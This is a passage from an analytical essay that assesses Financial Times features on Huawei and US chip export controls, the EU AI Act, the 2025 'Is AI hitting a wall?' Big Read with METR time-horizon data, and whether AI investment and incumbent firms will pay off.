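*Huawei's big comeback tests limits of US chip controls*, published a few weeks after the article on sales, is harder to classify. It draws on interviews with more than a dozen employees, business partners and experts to explain how Huawei rebuilt its chip business, as a Big Read would. But the FT had also obtained unreported details of the company's chip projects and seen an internal letter from May 2019, in which He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip unit, said the company had spent almost a decade preparing for such a ban. The FT's Chinese site reproduces the article without a series label.

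So "the Big Read explains and the news pages reveal" is a fair rule for large single facts but too strict for details. Competition probably explains much of this pattern. At least three other news organisations were investigating chip smuggling, and if a reporter saves a finding for a long feature, another outlet may publish it first. There is less risk in holding back an internal letter from 2019.

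### Huawei's chip and the question the FT left open

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor, the Kirin 9000S, that China was not supposed to be able to make. Outside engineers took the phone apart and confirmed within days that the chip was Chinese. *How Huawei made a cutting-edge chip in China and surprised the US* (2023), the FT's best-known feature on Chinese chips, followed on 30 November. The chip's existence was already known by then, but the feature explained how Huawei and its manufacturing partner had made it. Reprints omit the FT's series label, so the feature may not have been a Big Read, although it has the form of one.

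The FT interviewed dozens of insiders and experts, most of them unnamed, and concluded that the companies had put vast resources into the project with Chinese state support, and had made advances in AI chips possible. It then asked whether the Kirin proved that China could compete despite sanctions or the companies had "simply capture[d] lightning in a bottle".

Three years later the second possibility looks wrong. Huawei sells AI chips in large quantities, and Chinese buyers who used to avoid domestic chips now buy everything local manufacturers can produce. But the Kirin did not show that China had caught up. Both of the FT's 2026 articles put Chinese AI chips at least two generations behind Nvidia's best. The feature was right about the opening for AI chips, and it made sense to leave the larger question unanswered.

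"The vulnerabilities holding back Chinese industry", published on 30 June 2025, is one feature on this subject that certainly ran under the Big Read label. According to its standfirst, China had failed to overcome dozens of "choke points" in the essential building blocks of modern manufacturing. That is still true of advanced chips. The most important tool for making them is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export controls stop China from buying them.

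### Do the controls slow China down?

Huang has argued that the controls backfired. In May 2025 Fortune (2025) quoted him calling them "a failure" that had given Chinese companies the drive and government support to speed up their work. Nvidia had just taken a $5.5bn charge over the H20 restrictions, so he had an obvious interest in saying so, but people with no stake in Nvidia have made the same case. An opinion column in the Financial Times (2025) that March argued that every industrial power that tried to suppress a rival's technology had at best delayed it. An industry participant named Zhang told NPR (2025) at a Chinese chip exhibition that friction with the US was good for the country's chipmakers. NPR also put Beijing's spending on technological self-sufficiency at more than $200bn. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the restrictions pushed Beijing to move faster, though it notes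 that self-reliance was already a goal of the Made in China 2025 plan, years before the US tightened its chip rules in 2022.

Huawei's engineering gives this argument some support. At a conference in Shanghai in May 2026, He Tingbo presented a way of folding a chip's circuits into several layers, which adds computing power without needing smaller transistors, and so without EUV machines. Many analysts had thought China could not get past the 7-nanometre generation of chips with older equipment. Huawei also links hundreds of weaker processors into one system, and says it beats Nvidia's widely used NVL72 in total computing power and memory.

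The opposing case rests on what China still can't do. Huawei thinks the layered design is ready for phones, but He said it would not be ready for AI processors until 2030. Power use, overheating and the share of usable chips per batch remain problems. Western companies could also apply the same technique to better chips. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, cannot meet demand. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, worked with Huawei's processors on its V4 model, but people familiar with the matter told the FT that it did most of the training on Nvidia chips. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* concluded that the controls had effectively thwarted China's production of the most advanced chips. In 2023, *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, made a similar judgement about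 making such chips at scale.

Black-market prices are further evidence that enforcement has an effect. The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters, reported that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips sold in China for about 7mn yuan, or $1mn, in April 2026, against a US list price of around $550,000. Late in 2025 the price in China had been roughly 4mn yuan, close to the list price, so smuggled servers carried almost no premium until prosecutors went after the supply. That supports Wu and Olcott's account of a thriving market in 2025 and suggests that controls without enforcement cost Chinese buyers much less than Washington intended.

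Huawei's rising sales are weak evidence that its chips are catching up with Nvidia's, because sales would probably rise anyway when customers cannot buy from Nvidia. Beijing, as well as Washington, has kept Nvidia out of China. The US approved sales of the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, in late 2025, according to a timeline by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. None had shipped by spring 2026. A person with knowledge of the matter told the FT that Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips only abroad, while US regulators required Chinese customers to use them only in China.

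The two sides are partly answering different questions. There is strong evidence that the controls have left China with fewer and worse AI chips than it would otherwise have. They have also given Chinese chipmakers customers and revenue that would have gone to Nvidia. Morgan Stanley forecasts that domestic suppliers will hold 86 per cent of a $67bn Chinese market by 2030, but they could dominate that protected market and still be behind abroad. Whether the controls help the US therefore depends heavily on how much a lead in the next few years is worth. Delaying China by a few years could be decisive if AI systems soon do most AI research, but slower progress would give China time to build the industry that Huang warns about.

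### The EU AI Act

The FT has also written at length about European regulation, but open summaries of its two main articles do not show whether either was a Big Read. The first appeared in mid-July 2024, a few weeks before the EU's AI Act came into force. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, banning those that manipulate people and leaving video games unregulated.

The Week's *The EU's landmark AI Act 'rushed' out as countdown begins on compliance* reports the FT's main claim that ChatGPT's release in 2022 had "upended" work on the law, legislators hurried to add rules for large language models, and time pressure left many points open. An unnamed parliamentary aide who had helped draft the law called the result "a shot in the dark". By some estimates, the EU needed 60 to 70 further pieces of legislation to make the Act work. PYMNTS's *EU’s AI Legislation* (2024) says critics thought the law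 "undercooked".

Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the European Commission, has since supported the claim about haste, and he is a better source than the aide. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes an interview in which he spoke, under his own name, of "enormous time pressure" after ChatGPT. EU governments were a week from settling their version of the text when the chatbot appeared. The EU has also agreed to revise the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, and a columnist for IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, wondered whether more time at the start would have avoided some of the faults. The revision doesn't prove that it would have, because legislators also amend laws when companies lobby them.

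The second article, "How the EU botched its attempt to regulate AI", published in November 2025, was harsher. Cooley's *How the EU Botched Its Attempt to Regulate AI* (2025), a notice from the law firm, repeats its partner Patrick Van Eecke's criticism to the FT that the Commission's "fundamental error" was to treat AI as a product when it keeps changing. The study described in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* agrees that the rules adapt badly, but also argues that they are not ambitious enough and calls the recent changes a "partial retreat". Businesses that complain to the FT about compliance costs want a lighter law, while the Exeter study's criticism points towards one that is easier to update and asks more of companies.

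## Predictions about AI progress and the investment boom

*Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025), an FT Big Read published on 15 August 2025, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-5, suggested that AI progress was slowing. It made claims about the technology, policy in Washington and investment in AI. Enough has happened since to test most of them.

### The argument for a wall

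The reporters start with the poorly received launch of GPT-5, which Altman had called "a significant step along the path to AGI". Users soon posted examples of it mislabelling a map of the US, and experienced customers disliked its new personality. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said people had expected "something totally new" and hadn't got it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the industry, went further. He called GPT-5 the "central icon" of scaling, the method of improving models by training them with more data and computing power, and said "it didn't work".

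GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, though. Rohan Pandey, who worked on it at OpenAI, said that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times more computing power in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, but GPT-5 had no such increase. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reported this a week before the Big Read appeared. Altman blamed a shortage of chips. He said OpenAI could have built another giant model but would have disappointed the many people who wanted to use it, so it aimed for a good model that was cheap to run (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-5*).

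The reporters' claims about limits were better supported. They wrote that AI companies had used up the free training data on the internet and were now making deals with publishers. They disclosed that the FT has a content-sharing deal with OpenAI. Computing power was scarce too. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on several thousand Nvidia chips, and estimates for GPT-5 ran to hundreds of thousands. But the reporters left out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and learns from its successes. It doesn't depend on fresh text from the internet, and by August 2025 it was already producing large gains in mathematics and programming. This is consistent with LeCun's comment in the feature that there were diminishing returns from "pure LLMs trained with text", a narrower claim than the headline's.

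Stuart Russell compared the moment to the start of the AI winter of the 1980s, when the technology failed to earn a return and funding collapsed. He thought investors might "run for the exits" if they decided that AI was a bubble. His claim about the technology has turned out differently from his warning about finance.

The best evidence in the feature comes from Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, because his team had measured how models performed. GPT-5 was consistently mid-tier on tasks in scientific research, web use, coding and customer service, but it was cheap and much quicker than other models. *Press Coverage*, from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists the FT article among reports of the leaderboard's findings. Mowshowitz objects that the result describes only the default version of GPT-5, aimed at ordinary users, but he offers no evidence that Kapoor's team tested that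 version. A more serious problem is that Kapoor ranked GPT-5 against rivals from the same summer, and a good new model can rank in the middle if every company is improving quickly.

Kapoor also said that OpenAI and others wouldn't be placing engineers inside client companies if they were close to automating all human work. This is weak evidence, since a company can sell today's product while it works on the next one.

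Several passages don't fit the headline. The FT quotes Altman telling reporters that chatbots were "not going to get much better" but that the underlying models were "still getting better at a rapid rate". Investors were not very worried. Nvidia was worth $4.4tn, close to its record, and ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's annual recurring revenue to $12bn. By the end, the feature is mostly about how much business companies could do with existing models, a milder thesis than the one in the standfirst.

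### Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4

The journalist Garrison Lovely replied to the FT and several other outlets in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. His main objection was that they compared GPT-5 with competitors a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 as a leap over much older technology. GPT-5 solved 65 per cent of the real programming problems in the SWE-Bench Verified test, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo from late 2023. The price of processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fell from $37.50 to $3.44.

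Some older tests showed small gains, but only because scores had little room left to rise. GPT-4 had already jumped 42 points to 86 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which left later models at most 14 points to gain.

Lovely preferred a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on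 another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table gives Lovely's figures, with the doubling times that follow from them.

| Model | Months since the model above | Time horizon | Increase | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | – | 9 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 34 | 5 minutes | 33-fold | 6.7 months |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27-fold | 6.1 months |

Lovely took these numbers as a sign of a relative slowdown because the second increase is smaller. He conceded too much, because the second increase also took five months less. The time horizon therefore doubled slightly faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than before.

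His comparison covers 29 months, so it could miss a stall in early 2025 after fast progress for most of that time, which was roughly what people feared in August. In the week after the Big Read, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked at shorter periods and calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far in 2025, against 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, also noted that there had been no very large jumps, although some arguments had pointed to time horizons of eight hours by then. GPT-5 therefore fell short of high hopes but was not below the trend. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, had called it "somewhat above-trend" when it came out.

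### The Brundage quotation

One of the people the FT quoted was Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to lead OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI. The first published version quoted him only as saying that as AI finds useful applications, it makes sense for people to focus on those more than on "abstract ideas like AGI". Readers would have thought he supported the thesis.

In his next sentence, Brundage had told the FT nearly the opposite, that these technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly" and that what people could see was very limited compared with what was coming. When Lovely asked about it, Brundage said the FT had cut him off, and he posted the full quotation on X. In another post, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he described the first sentence as diplomatic "throat clearing" and added "lesson learned!"

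The FT then restored the missing sentence. Mowshowitz credits the paper for this but points out that most readers would have seen the misleading version. Lovely complains that the FT changed the article without noting the change in a correction. Neither reports a reply from the FT.

Reporters often trim quotations, and this cut could have been an ordinary mistake made to save space. Lovely's suspicion that the FT had chosen its story in advance needs more evidence than one shortened quotation, especially in a feature with so many other qualifications. But he is right about the correction, because the cut changed which side an expert appeared to be on, and people who read the article on its first day had no way of learning that. Lovely's own article ends with a note correcting a figure he got wrong about GPT-4.

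### Why Washington reopened H20 sales

The reporters also wrote that suspicions of a slowdown were "already starting to feed into US trade and tech policy". As evidence, they cited a post on X by David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, that called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself", and Trump's deal with Huang soon after to restart sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Analysts told the FT that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to spreading American chips and models around the world.

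The dates don't fit, because the decision to allow H20 sales again came before GPT-5. The administration had blocked the chip in April. On Monday 14 July, Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences to resume sales, and Fortune (2025) reported this the next morning. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, more than three weeks later, and Sacks wrote his post two days after that.

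Over the weekend of 9 and 10 August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD struck a deal to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these chips in China, and Trump confirmed it on the Monday. The terms were still unclear at the end of the month. Fortune reported that the government had yet to publish a regulation on the payment, and Nvidia left Chinese sales out of its forecast.

Officials might have lost faith in AGI before GPT-5 came out, which would support a weaker version of the FT's claim, but there are simpler explanations for the licences. Analysts quoted in *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) saw them as part of a trade truce. China had stopped exporting rare earths, metals that American carmakers and arms manufacturers depend on, and Washington needed the exports to resume. In mid-July the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave another reason, saying the US should sell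 China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Mowshowitz says the administration had made market share for American chips its priority months earlier. Officials had already made their decision when GPT-5 came out, though its release gave them a new argument for it.

Lovely was so concerned about the political effects of articles like the FT's that he also mistakenly placed the H20 decision after Sacks's post.

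### AI progress since August 2025

Later measurements are strong evidence against a wall in AI progress. METR's figures need some care because it has changed its set of tasks more than once. In January 2026, it moved to a larger set (METR, 2026), which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, to about three and a half hours, and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. The revision makes the gap between the two generations more than twice as wide as Lovely had thought. It also shows how much any single estimate depends on the choice of tasks.

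By then models were becoming too capable for the tests to measure. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her prediction already felt much too conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

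METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were still improving fast but had become harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that growth remained exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer. This indicates no slowdown on these tasks, although the new results cannot be compared directly with GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes because the tasks differ.

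Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, supports the same conclusion by another method. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a METR study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models have climbed the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's estimate of the speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times.

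The sceptics were right that models are much better at work a computer can check than at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, asked about these results, was not surprised. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of employees.

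But performance on judgment is rising as well. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI doing AI research was probably responsible for most of the company's acceleration. The FT's June 2026 feature on self-improvement was about this process. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because, as the assessment discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

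### Whether the spending pays off

Russell's financial warning is harder to judge. He said a collapse could come "really, really, really fast", and almost 16 months later it had not come. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) noted in February that the four big platform companies planned to invest $650bn during the year. Nvidia's sales depend on such spending, so they are weak evidence of whether those companies will get their money back.

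Anthropic is a better test because it both buys computing power and sells AI. Evans put its annualised revenue at $14bn in February 2026, and the FT reported that it had reached $65bn by July. Few readers of "Is AI hitting a wall?" would have expected this growth, since OpenAI's annualised revenue was $12bn when that feature came out.

But Anthropic's plans are expensive. In February it was reportedly considering commitments for at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity. By Evans's rule of thumb of $30bn to $50bn a gigawatt, that would cost at least $300bn, which was 21 years of revenue at February's rate but less than five at July's. The cost will look manageable if revenue keeps growing like that, but if growth stops, Anthropic will need investors to pay for much of it, because its revenue also has to cover running its models and paying its staff. Nobody yet knows how fast revenue will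 grow, so the return on the investment boom is still uncertain.

Lex addressed a related question, in a different format, in its "$9tn bust" piece of 28 March 2026. According to the standfirst, as listed by QOSHE, the biggest spenders might never recover their investment but would very probably survive. Unlike Russell's picture of everyone running for the exits, this distinguishes a poor return from a collapse.

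### Whether established companies will survive AI

By early 2026 some investors worried instead that AI would work so well that it would ruin existing businesses. *Investors are betting on AI chaos. History suggests otherwise* (Waters, 2026), a Big Read of 3 April, opens with the absurd case of Algorhythm, a $2mn company that used to make karaoke machines. US transport shares plunged after it claimed in a press release that its software could eliminate the wasted journeys of the world's lorries. More seriously, software shares lost $830bn in a week after Anthropic adapted its coding agent to other office work.

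Waters argues that the internet destroyed fewer companies than people expected in the 1990s. Most internet start-ups ran out of cash before their markets were ready. Bill Janeway, an investor during that boom, told him that online shopping stalled until other businesses developed services to handle large volumes of orders. The delay gave established companies time to adapt or buy their challengers. Walmart, long seen as Amazon's chief victim, bought the online retailer Jet.com for $3.3bn in 2016 and was recently worth more than $1tn.

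He presents the opposing argument fairly. Law firms charge by the hour, software companies by the number of users and advertising agencies by the number of staff, so all lose revenue if AI lets customers manage with fewer people. Rebecca Lynn, a venture capitalist, thinks it "really impossible" for a huge company to throw out its plans and start again. The legal research firm Casetext did so when it got early access to GPT-4, but then sold itself to an incumbent, Thomson Reuters, for $650mn, which supports both arguments.

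Walmart is a convenient example because it survived. Evans, who worked at an investment bank during the dotcom boom, points out that the internet did disrupt some industries, most obviously newspapers. He also argues that the internet of 1999 did not mainly destroy other industries, whereas the most obvious effect of AI is to remove costs and with them the need for some companies' products. The history of the internet is therefore less reassuring than Waters's headline implies.

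His argument about delay has held up better. Waters reported doubts about whether AI agents could handle the open-ended conditions of most office work, and the November tests by METR and Epoch AI support those doubts for now. But the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every few months, so a company that expects to have the ten years Walmart had to adapt is taking a risk.

There is also a gap between the two halves of the headline, because investors can be right to sell shares in a company that survives. Evans thinks very few serious people expect AI to replace business software, but many expect more competition and lower margins, and private equity firms have put up to $1tn into such companies over the past decade. If margins fall, the companies could muddle through as Waters predicts while their shareholders lose heavily.

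For the same reason, software share prices since April cannot settle the question. Evans remembers investors in the dotcom crash marking shares down twice for the same news, and investors can be just as badly informed when they push prices back up. Earnings are a better but slower test, because many customers buy software on contracts of a year or more and keep paying until the contracts expire. Waters also gives no date by which incumbents should have adapted. The first real evidence will come from renewals, when customers with fewer employees decide how many users they still need to pay for.
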